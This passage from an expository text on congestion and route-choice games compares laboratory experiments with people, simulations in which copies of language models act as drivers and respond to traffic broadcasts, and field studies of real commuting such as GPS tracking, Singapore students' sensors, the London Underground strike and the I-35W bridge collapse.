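Laboratory conditions should make it easier in some ways for traffic to settle, because the same people use the same roads in every round and there are no accidents, bad weather or visitors. Changing conditions therefore cannot explain why traffic kept fluctuating in the Bonn and Tianjin groups.

Weak incentives might explain why participants kept changing routes. In Bonn, a point was worth 0.015 German marks, so a player who deviated from the equilibrium while everyone else kept to it lost at most 0.045 marks, or about two euro cents. In the turn-taking experiment, 100 points were worth one cent, and a pair that cooperated perfectly for 300 rounds would have earned three euros each. With so little money at stake, people may change routes out of curiosity or boredom, whereas a commuter who tries another road risks being late for work.

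Participants also make decisions much faster than commuters do. In the Bonn sessions they made 200 in about an hour and a half, or less than half a minute for each. A commuter choosing once per working day would take almost a year to make that many. The participants still remembered the last few rounds clearly and had no time to form the habits that a year of commuting can produce.

To imitate larger populations, some researchers combine people with simulated drivers, but this can change what the experiment measures. In *An Experimental Study on Learning Correlated Equilibrium in Routing Games*, Zhu and Savla (2022) tested 33 students one at a time, for 100 rounds each. A navigation service that knew the varying traffic conditions recommended one of three routes. If all drivers followed the recommendations, none could expect to gain by ignoring them, and total travel time would be about 13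 per cent lower than at the equilibrium without the service. Participants also saw a rating out of 5, based on their own reviews and those of earlier participants.

Participants followed about 87 per cent of the recommendations over the whole experiment, and the rating rose from 2.5 to about 4.7 by the last session. But the researchers had told them to follow recommendations in proportion to the rating, and the review slider started at the maximum. Travel times came from a model of the other drivers, so a participant's choice did not affect the traffic in that round. The bonus of up to ten dollars depended on how closely a participant's choices resembled those of earlier participants, not on travel time. People who did as the instructions suggested would have produced much the same result even if they had not learned that the recommendations saved them time.

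## Experiments with language-model agents

Researchers have also repeated these experiments with language models in place of people. In each round, a program sends the model a prompt describing the roads, the player's past trips and any traffic news, and the model replies with a route. Unlike players who use Hedge, these agents have no fixed update rule. Their only memory of earlier rounds is what the prompt contains, and adding one sentence to the prompt can change their choices even if every cost stays the same.

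### Copies of one model

Agents that are copies of one model also tend to choose alike. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked 16 models and 301 people to name things such as a city or a colour. Two copies of the same model gave the same answer 58 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for two people. When they were told that only different answers would earn a reward, these rates fell to 27 and 4 per cent. Pairing different models or making their output more random reduced agreement, but people were still better at giving different answers.

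Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, studied a game in which eleven agents each pick one of two sides and the smaller side wins. This is a congestion game with two identical roads, where the cost jumps once more than five players use a road. Some agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest on the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A win was worth 1 point and a loss −1. A single Pro agent scored 0.11 points per round more than the weaker agents, a difference that could easily be chance. When there were six Pro agents, each scored 0.33 points per round less than the weaker agents. The Pro agents' choices had a pairwise correlation of about 0.24, and when all six pick the same side, they form the majority and lose. Each condition had only one to three runs.

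In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026), three or four agents decided each round whether to use a resource with room for one or two. Larger models exceeded the capacity in 72.5 per cent of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8 per cent. When three agents compete for one place, this game's symmetric mixed equilibrium has each agent request it half the time, which exceeds the capacity in 50 per cent of rounds. If each agent requested it with probability 1/3, the rate would fall to 26 per cent, but that is not an equilibrium. The smaller models' result is therefore not clearly worse than equilibrium play. The comparison between model sizes is also uncertain, because other conditions differed between runs.

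### Fifty agents and four broadcasts

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, tested how a daily traffic broadcast affects such agents. Fifty copies of GPT-5.4 mini chose between two identical roads for 60 daily rounds. A road's travel time was 20 minutes plus 80 times the share of agents on it, so an even split gave everyone a 60-minute trip. The program assigned roads at random on the first day. After that, each agent saw the rules, the roads it had taken and its travel times over the last five days, and the day's broadcast. The prompt also included an instruction to consider how other drivers might react to the same information.

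There were four versions of the broadcast:

- no report
- the previous day's travel times on both roads
- a tip naming the road that had been less crowded the day before
- the same tip, plus a warning that many drivers were expected to see it and switch to that road, which might then become congested.

The table shows the results for rounds 6 to 60. Travel times and switching rates are medians over ten runs, and the other columns are means.

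| Broadcast | Travel time (minutes) | Agents switching each day | Agents choosing yesterday's emptier road | Extra minutes from bias | Extra minutes from variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No report | 96 | 99% | 96% | 34 | 0 |
| Travel times | 71 | 66% | 69% | 6 | 5 |
| Tip | 64 | 71% | 54% | 0 | 4 |
| Tip and warning | 95 | 7% | 4% | 34 | 0 |

Without a report, the agents overreacted together, like Hedge players whose step size is too large. In one run, 29 agents were on road A and 21 on road B on the second day. All 29 left the slower road A, while 19 of the other 21 stayed on B, so the next day 2 agents were on A and 48 on B. From then on, nearly all the agents changed roads every day. They synchronised without a shared report because most of them had just had the same slow trip.

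With the warning, about 96 per cent of agents stayed on one road. They seem to have expected others to leave it for the advertised road. Hardly anyone did, so the advertised road stayed nearly empty and the same broadcast appeared the next morning. In one run, 89 per cent of the agents' stated reasons mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road. This is weak evidence of how they decided, because the required format made them give the route before the reason.

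This crowded state is far from equilibrium. With 47 agents on the crowded road and 3 on the other, the trip on the crowded road takes 95.2 minutes, while an agent who switched alone would need only 26.4. Ezaki and colleagues continued all ten runs to round 100, and the crowding persisted in every one. In runs with 20 agents, even those who took the emptier road almost always went back to the crowded one the next day.

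Travel times are almost the same without a report as with the warning. Daily play is not near equilibrium in either case, but average play is close to it without a report. Each agent then uses both roads about equally often, and if all agents chose independently with those frequencies, neither road would be better. With the warning, daily play is nearly constant, so its average is not near equilibrium either. Regret does not vanish, because an agent who always took the advertised road would save more than an hour a day.

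### Bias and variation

The last two columns of the table come from a short calculation. Let f be the share of agents who choose the road that was emptier the day before. The other road then carries 1 − f, and the average travel time that day is 60 + 160(f − ½)². Averaged over many days, this becomes

60 + 160 · [(mean of f − ½)² + variance of f]

The first term in the brackets measures a lasting bias towards or away from yesterday's emptier road, and the second measures how much the response varies from day to day. The mean of f is 0.96 without a report and 0.04 with the warning. These values are equally far from one half, which is why the costs are so similar. With the tip alone, the mean is close to one half, and almost all the extra cost comes from variation.

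The researchers also simulated learners who averaged past travel times and chose roads using the logit formula. Publishing the travel times on both roads raised these learners' average trip from 61 to 91 minutes but lowered the GPT agents' average from 96 to 71. The same information can therefore have opposite effects on stability in different populations.

### Changing the message

In other runs, the broadcast changed on day 31. When travel times replaced the tip and warning, at least 96 per cent of agents immediately chose the road that had been emptier, so that road became the crowded one. Within a few days, trips took about as long as in runs that had published travel times from the start. When the tip and warning replaced the travel times, no agent took the advertised road the next day. The outcome therefore depended much more on the current message than on how traffic had divided before.

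Warning only some agents worked better than warning all of them. In groups of 20, the researchers gave some agents the tip and the warning, and showed the rest the published travel times. Trips averaged 71 minutes with nobody warned, 65 with five agents warned and 95 with all 20 warned. About 70 per cent of agents who saw the travel times chose the road that had been emptier the day before, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw the warning, so warning roughly 30 per cent of the group brings the average share choosing that road close to one half. Warning some agents was still no better than giving everyone the tip alone.

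The exact wording also mattered. One paraphrase of the warning left the result unchanged, while another reduced the average trip to 83 minutes. Adding yesterday's travel times to the warning reduced the average to 86 minutes, but adding them to the tip alone increased it from 64 to 80 minutes.

### Other models and reasoning

The warning also reduced the share of agents choosing the advertised road, from 26 to 13 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 24 to 13 per cent for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Average trips became only 3 minutes longer for Claude and 5 minutes longer for Gemini, partly because these agents already avoided the advertised road without a warning. The warning increased their bias but made their choices steadier, and the two effects partly cancelled out.

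Ezaki and colleagues classed a run as frozen if the split was at least 75:25 on average, no more than 20 per cent of agents switched each day, and the same road stayed busier for at least ten days. All ten original runs with the warning met all three criteria. No Claude or Gemini run did, although three Claude runs failed only because their switching rate was less than one percentage point above the limit.

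Some models can produce intermediate reasoning before they answer. With reasoning on, GPT-5.4 mini's trips under the warning averaged 70 minutes at low effort and 75 at medium effort, compared with about 92 without it. The warning still lengthened trips in every pair of runs, but no run froze. A newer model, GPT-6 Luna, did worse with reasoning. At its default setting, all ten runs froze, and trips averaged 92 minutes with the tip alone and 90 with the warning. Without reasoning, no run froze, and trips averaged 68 minutes with the tip alone and 78 with the warning.

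### People in the same game

Twelve groups of 20 people played the game for 40 rounds, six with published travel times and six with the tip and warning. Trips averaged 62.0 minutes with published times and 61.8 with the tip and warning, while 20 people choosing by coin flip would average 62.0. GPT groups of the same size averaged 73 and 96 minutes, respectively. As in the earlier laboratory experiments, the human groups were balanced on average, but their loads kept varying.

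The people differed from one another much more than the agents did. Under the warning, 98 of 100 GPT agents took the advertised road on less than a tenth of days, compared with 11 of 120 people. On average, people took the advertised road 51 per cent of the time, but some usually followed the tip and others usually avoided it, and they tended to keep these habits throughout the game. The comparison is not exact, because people earned a bonus for shorter trips and their instructions did not ask them to anticipate other drivers' reactions.

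The researchers then formed 24 mixed groups of 20 players and gave every group the tip and warning. The human players knew that some players were AI agents, but not how many.

| Agents among 20 players | People's choice of the advertised road | People's average trip | Agents' average trip | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65% | 61.3 | 61.2 | 61.3 |
| 10 | 83% | 57.2 | 66.5 | 61.9 |
| 15 | 91% | 43.5 | 80.2 | 71.0 |

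The agents almost never took the advertised road, while people took it more and more often. In groups with 15 agents, the share of people who took it rose from 62 per cent in the first few rounds to 95 per cent in the last ten. People did this without knowing the make-up of the group. On average, they estimated the proportion of agents at between 63 and 69 per cent in all three kinds of group, although the true figures were 25, 50 and 75 per cent.

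If all 15 agents take the same road, the most even split the five people can achieve is 15:5, by all taking the other road. The agents' trips then take 80 minutes and the people's take 40. None of the people could save time by switching roads, but an agent who switched alone would save 36 minutes. If travellers let such agents choose their routes, those travellers would suffer most of the delay from crowding.

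Each of the eight sets had three groups, one each with five, ten and 15 agents. In every set, the group with 15 agents was less balanced than the group with five. The planned test gives a p-value of 0.004 if the sets are independent, but 0.06 if sets recruited at the same time are treated as one unit, which is the lowest value possible with so few units. Groups that needed more people also filled first, and the researchers arranged some of the later sessions after seeing earlier results. Even so, every group with 15 agents was less balanced than every group with five or ten.

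### How the history is presented

Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025), in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, kept the game fixed and changed how the prompt described past rounds. Eighteen GPT-4o agents played for 40 rounds on networks from one of Rapoport and colleagues' Braess experiments. The first network had two routes, each costing 210 plus 10 times the number of agents on it, so the equilibrium was a 9:9 split at a cost of 300 each. The second added a crossing route that was never worse than the others. The equilibrium was then for all 18 agents to take it, at a cost of 360 each.

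The researchers tested all eight combinations of three choices about the prompt. The prompt contained either the full transcript of earlier rounds, including the agent's own replies, or a short summary. It showed either the agent's payoffs or its "regret", and it either included or omitted the number of agents on each route. "Regret" here means the agent's deviation gain for a single day, which is how much more it could have earned that day on the best route. It differs from regret over many rounds.

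On the two-route network, average loads were close to 9:9 in most conditions, but loads swung widely from day to day. With full transcripts, the less popular route carried only about 15 per cent of agents on a typical day, or roughly three of the 18. At a 15:3 split, an agent on the busier route could cut its cost from 360 to 250 by switching. With summaries, the less popular route carried about 40 per cent, and agents switched less often. Goodyear and colleagues measured the correlation between the round number and the distance from equilibrium. Play moved steadily towards equilibrium with summaries but showed little or no such trend with transcripts.

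The description of the past changed the result even more on the Braess network. The table shows the average number of agents on the crossing route.

| Information in the prompt | Full transcript | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs and everyone's choices | 4.7 | 10.9 |
| Payoffs and own choices only | 8.3 | 15.9 |
| Regret and everyone's choices | 9.9 | 17.4 |
| Regret and own choices only | 17.5 | 17.7 |

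Human participants averaged 14.8. Showing regret makes this game much easier, because an agent on the crossing route always sees a regret of zero and has no reason to leave. Information about other agents made play less stable. Based on the replies, Goodyear and colleagues suggest that this information led agents to predict others wrongly, and that full transcripts led them to react mainly to the latest round. They call these observations anecdotal.

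### Forty agents who settled

Liu, Yang and Yin (2025), in *LLM-ABM for Transportation*, simulated 40 language-model commuters over 20 days. Route 1 took 20 + 3n minutes with n agents on it, and route 2 took 40 + n. On the first day, all 40 agents chose route 1 because it was faster when empty, and their trips took 140 minutes. After six days of adjustment, 15 agents were on route 1 and 25 on route 2, both routes took 65 minutes, and the agents stopped switching. This is an exact pure equilibrium, since an agent who moved to route 2 would take 66 minutes and one who moved to route 1 would take 68.

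The agents' design made this outcome more likely. Their prompts described human-like inertia, so some agents stayed on route 1 while others tried route 2, much as in the convergence proofs. In a separate simulation, Liu and colleagues had agents choose when to leave for work and found that those without inertia made larger adjustments and converged more slowly or not at all. The route-choice result comes from a single 20-day simulation, so it does not show how reliably such agents settle.

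### Why the results differ

The prompt is a likely reason why Liu and colleagues' agents settled while the GPT agents without a report kept crossing back and forth. Liu and colleagues encouraged inertia, whereas Ezaki and colleagues told about a third of their agents that they "react quickly when your commute gets slow". The amount of feedback does not explain the difference, because both groups learned only from their own trips. The models and cost functions also differed, so inertia may not account for the whole difference.

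Group size seems to matter less, at least between 20 and 50 agents. GPT groups of these two sizes had similar travel times, both with published times and with the warning. A longer memory did not prevent the lasting crowding. Agents under the warning still averaged 97 minutes when they saw their full history instead of the last five days.

Whether agents reason before choosing may explain some of the contrast with the GPT-4o experiments. Goodyear and colleagues asked their agents to think step by step first, while the main GPT-5.4 mini runs used no reasoning. But reasoning made crowding worse with GPT-6 Luna, so it does not reduce crowding in every model.

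All of these route-choice experiments, except those that included people, used groups made up of copies of a single model. Mixing different models might reduce the crowding, since Ballestero and colleagues found that different models agree less often than copies of the same model do. But mixing would help only if the models' biases differed enough to offset one another, and the warning pushed GPT-5.4 mini, Claude and Gemini in the same direction.

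## Observations of real traffic

On real roads, unlike in the laboratory, researchers do not know the cost functions and have to estimate travel times from traffic counts, sensors or GPS traces. To test for a Wardrop equilibrium, they then check whether all the routes used between two places took equally long and no unused route was faster.

Both conditions are hard to check. Demand changes daily, so the equilibrium does too, and a gap between two routes on one morning may be due to an accident or heavy rain. Drivers also care about tolls, reliability and traffic lights, so someone on a slower route may not want to switch. There is also no record of how long a route would have taken if nobody used it. A city has too many possible routes to examine them all. *Data-Driven Models of Selfish Routing* (Benita, Bilò and colleagues, 2020) shortens the list by assuming that commuters consider only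 paths whose travel time on empty roads is within a fixed percentage of the lowest.

### Do drivers take the fastest route?

For *Do People Use the Shortest Path?*, Zhu and Levinson (2015) used GPS devices to track the cars of randomly recruited Minneapolis–St Paul residents for eight to thirteen weeks. They estimated travel times from these cars' movements, calculated the fastest route for each trip, and compared it with the route the driver took.

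About 34 per cent of all trips followed the fastest route exactly. Many of these were short trips with only one sensible route. Among commutes, the share was 13.5 per cent, or 21.7 per cent if a route could differ from the fastest one over up to a tenth of its length.

On about half of all trips, the driver's route took less than 30 seconds longer than the fastest one, and on almost 90 per cent, less than five minutes longer. Most trips therefore met the condition for an approximate equilibrium with ε at five minutes, but five minutes is a loose standard when the average commute in the area takes 24 minutes. About 30 per cent of commutes took at least a fifth longer than the fastest route.

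Some of this gap probably comes from the method. The calculated fastest route is the minimum of many estimates, so errors tend to make it look faster than it was. A driver who stopped briefly to drop off a child could also appear to have chosen a bad route. The data are hard to reconcile with an exact equilibrium in travel time, but drivers could still be at an equilibrium in whatever mix of time, comfort and convenience they care about.

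Even a good match with equilibrium routes would be weak evidence that drivers have learned from traffic. *Searching for empirical evidence on traffic equilibrium* (2018) found that about 28 per cent of observed routes fully matched the fastest route at the travel times drivers experienced. The share was also about 28 per cent at the travel times on empty roads. A model in which drivers ignore congestion would therefore fit the data about as well as an equilibrium model. The share was 18 per cent for routes that would minimise total travel time.

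### Students in Singapore

Monnot, Benita and Piliouras (2017), in *Routing Games in the Wild*, used data from Singapore's National Science Experiment, in which students wore a sensor that logged their position every 13 seconds for up to four days. After cleaning, the data covered 32,588 morning trips to school by 15,875 students, some by car and some by bus or metro.

More than a third of the students with repeated trips changed their means of transport. Among those who used the same means every day, about 94 per cent also took the same route, so only about six in ten of the students with repeated trips kept to both the same transport and the same route.

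A few days of data also cannot show that someone has stopped learning. The average student contributed 2.44 trips. A commuter who changes route once every 20 school days would repeat the previous school day's route 95 per cent of the time, which is about what the researchers observed.

To find out whether students could have arrived sooner, Monnot and colleagues grouped those who lived in the same 400-metre square, left within the same 20 minutes, went to the same school, and used the same mode of transport (car or public transport). A student's "imitation-regret" was how much longer their trip took than the fastest trip in the group that day. This is closer to the gain from deviating on a single day than to regret over many rounds, and it misses any faster route that nobody in the group took.

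Excluding the fastest student in each group, the median imitation-regret was 4 minutes 40 seconds and the mean was about six minutes, on trips that averaged about 29 minutes. Imitation-regret exceeded 22 minutes for 5 per cent of students.

These numbers do not show that the typical student chose badly. Suppose two neighbours have the same average trip time, and their daily times are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of five minutes. Each morning, the slower trip would take longer by a median of 4 minutes 46 seconds and a mean of 5 minutes 38 seconds, although neither neighbour could expect to gain by copying the other. The gap would exceed 22 minutes on only about one morning in 500, so this kind of chance variation does not explain the longest delays. Some of those may be sensor errors.

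The researchers also checked whether the same student was always the fastest. This was true in 113 of the 230 groups that had the same members on at least two days. They interpret this as a sign of consistency, but with two students observed on two days, the same student would be fastest both times in half of the groups by chance alone. Most groups were probably about that small, since the average was fewer than 2.5 trips per group.

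To estimate the inefficiency of the whole system, Monnot and colleagues divided recorded travel times by the times Google Directions gave for the same trips in light traffic. They call this ratio the "stress of catastrophe", which Monnot, Benita and Piliouras (2022) rename the "free-flow index" in the journal version. The ratio was 1.34 overall, 1.18 for public transport and 1.86 for cars. No distribution of traffic could make trips faster than they would be on empty roads, so the ratio is an upper limit on how much time better coordination could save.

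The overall figure is well below 2.151, the worst possible price of anarchy when travel times rise with the fourth power of load, as engineers often assume. But public transport brings the average down, and for cars alone the limit of 1.86 is too high to show that selfish routing adds little travel time. The estimate also depends on how one defines an ideal trip. In an earlier version of the study, *How bad is selfish routing in practice?*, Monnot, Benita and Piliouras (2017) put the overall inefficiency between 1.11 and 1.22. The later version removes waiting time from the ideal public-transport trip, which probably explains much of the difference.

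### The London Underground strike

A disruption can reveal whether commuters were already on their best route, which ordinary records cannot. If they were, those who had to try another should go back as soon as they can.

On 5 and 6 February 2014, a strike closed 171 of the London Underground's 270 stations for at least part of the time. In *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015) tracked 18,113 regular morning commuters through their Oyster cards, electronic tickets that record where and when a passenger enters and leaves. Before the strike, they made their usual journey on about 84 per cent of days.

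The researchers compared commuters who changed their usual journey during the strike with those who did not. The second group provides an estimate of how much habits would have changed anyway. After the strike, the first group's probability of making their usual journey fell by 5.7 percentage points more than the second group's.

Larcom and colleagues estimated how many people had switched by looking at 6,946 commuters who had made the same journey every working day before the strike. By 14 February, the share making a different journey was 5.4 percentage points higher among those whose journey had changed during the strike than among the rest.

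However, commuters partly chose whether to change their journey during the strike, and those who did may have been more open to change in general. Comparing people whose usual stations closed with people whose stations stayed open reduces this problem, and gives a difference of 2.6 points. Larcom and colleagues think this estimate is too low. The cards do not show where passengers change trains, so the comparison group includes some people who would have had to find another route because their interchange had closed.

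The data also end six working days after the strike, so we cannot tell whether people changed routes permanently. On the other hand, the strike gave commuters only two crowded days to find a better route, so others may have had one and missed it.

Trips by commuters who had changed their journey during the strike became about 1 per cent shorter relative to other commuters' trips, or roughly 20 seconds on a 32-minute trip. More than half of this difference came from the other commuters' trips becoming slightly longer. The cards do not record the walk at either end or how crowded the trains were, so the new journeys may have been better in ways the researchers could not measure.

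People seem to have missed these routes partly because they had poor information. The Underground map distorts distances, and the strike tended to have a larger effect where the distortion was greater. Larcom and colleagues calculate that a rational commuter would have chosen not to experiment only if trying the best untested route for one day cost more than £380. They consider so high a cost implausible and conclude that people experiment too little. The figure depends on converting a small average time saving into money and assuming that the saving lasts four years.

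This problem arises when players see only their own costs. Their daily play can look settled because they have stopped trying alternatives. The strike is weaker evidence of how drivers react to each other, because a train takes about the same time however many passengers choose it.

### The Minneapolis bridge collapse

The I-35W bridge in Minneapolis carried about 140,000 vehicle trips a day across the Mississippi until it collapsed on 1 August 2007. Zhu and Levinson (2010), in *Traffic Flow and Road User Impacts of the Collapse of the I-35W*, used detectors in the road to count morning traffic entering five areas around the site, each larger than the last.

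| Area | Approximate radius | Fall in traffic after a week | Stable or recovered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate surroundings | 0.5 miles | 67% | 24 August, more than 40% below the old level |
| Bridge and main detour | 2.5 miles | 25% | 28 September |
| Minneapolis | 5.5 miles | 6.5% | 24 August |
| Both city centres | 8.5 miles | None notable | No adjustment needed |
| Metropolitan area | 15 miles | None notable | No adjustment needed |

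Zhu and Levinson say traffic near the bridge took about six weeks to adjust, although the dates in the table range from about three weeks to eight. Total freeway traffic barely changed, so most drivers had not stayed at home. They seem to have avoided the area even where the remaining roads had room, and then gradually returned. There was no such dip in the same months of 2006.

By contrast, when Minnesota closed two miles of Highway 36 for construction in May 2007, after months of announcements, traffic outside the immediate site adapted at once. Advance notice may therefore shorten the adjustment, but the roads in the two cases also differed in size, and only the unplanned closure involved the shock of a fatal accident. A partial motorway collapse near Oakland in April 2007 also led to a dip in traffic and a gradual recovery, but the dip was much smaller.

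When the replacement bridge opened in September 2008, traffic on it immediately reached a steady level 15 to 30 per cent below that of 2006. Eight months later it was still 14 per cent below its level of two years earlier, a larger drop than on the network as a whole. Zhu and Levinson suggest that drivers had grown used to their detours or were reluctant to return to the site of the tragedy.

The detectors count vehicles without identifying them, so these percentages do not measure the share of travellers who changed permanently. Some former users may have moved house or changed jobs in the intervening year. The alternatives had also improved, because the state had turned Highway 280, part of the official detour, into a freeway and kept it that way for many months after the new bridge opened. Fewer drivers would therefore use the bridge at equilibrium, even without habit or fear. Zhu and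 Levinson estimate that the new bridge reduced total travel cost by only 0.2 to 0.3 per cent, so many of the drivers who kept their detours may have lost very little.

Traffic counts can also remain stable while many drivers keep switching routes. If 10 per cent of a bridge's 140,000 daily trips moved to other routes each day, and about as many moved back, all independently, the daily total would typically change by only about 170 vehicles, or 0.1 per cent. Zhu and Levinson called traffic stable when it varied by less than five percentage points from week to week, so their test could not detect such switching. Stable counts also do not show that route times are equal, because counts would be just as stable if every driver kept to a habitual route even when another was faster.

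### Navigation apps

Navigation apps could bring traffic closer to equilibrium by telling drivers about faster routes they would not have tried, but they could also send too many drivers to the same road at once. The field data described above cannot show which effect is stronger. The Minneapolis traffic counts run from 2006 to 2009, before most drivers had such an app on their phones, and neither the Singapore sensors nor the Oyster cards recorded what information people looked up.

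Bittihn and Schadschneider simulated individual cars on a Braess network, where adding a road can make trips longer. Some drivers relied on their own past travel times, while others received app-style predictions. Traffic reached equilibrium with both kinds of information, including in cases where the added road made trips longer. But when Ezaki and colleagues simulated learners choosing between two identical roads, publishing the previous day's travel times made the average trip much longer. One likely reason for the difference is that these learners all chose at the same time each day, whereas Bittihn and Schadschneider's cars circulated and chose at different moments.

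To measure the effect on real roads, researchers would need to vary, independently of traffic conditions, how many drivers receive the information. Comparing days with high and low app use could be misleading, because people are more likely to check an app when they expect delays. The measurements would also have to be frequent. If two parallel roads alternated every 15 minutes between trips of 20 and 40 minutes, with one fast whenever the other was slow, both would average 30 minutes over an hour. Hourly data would then suggest an equilibrium even though drivers were switching back and forth between the roads.
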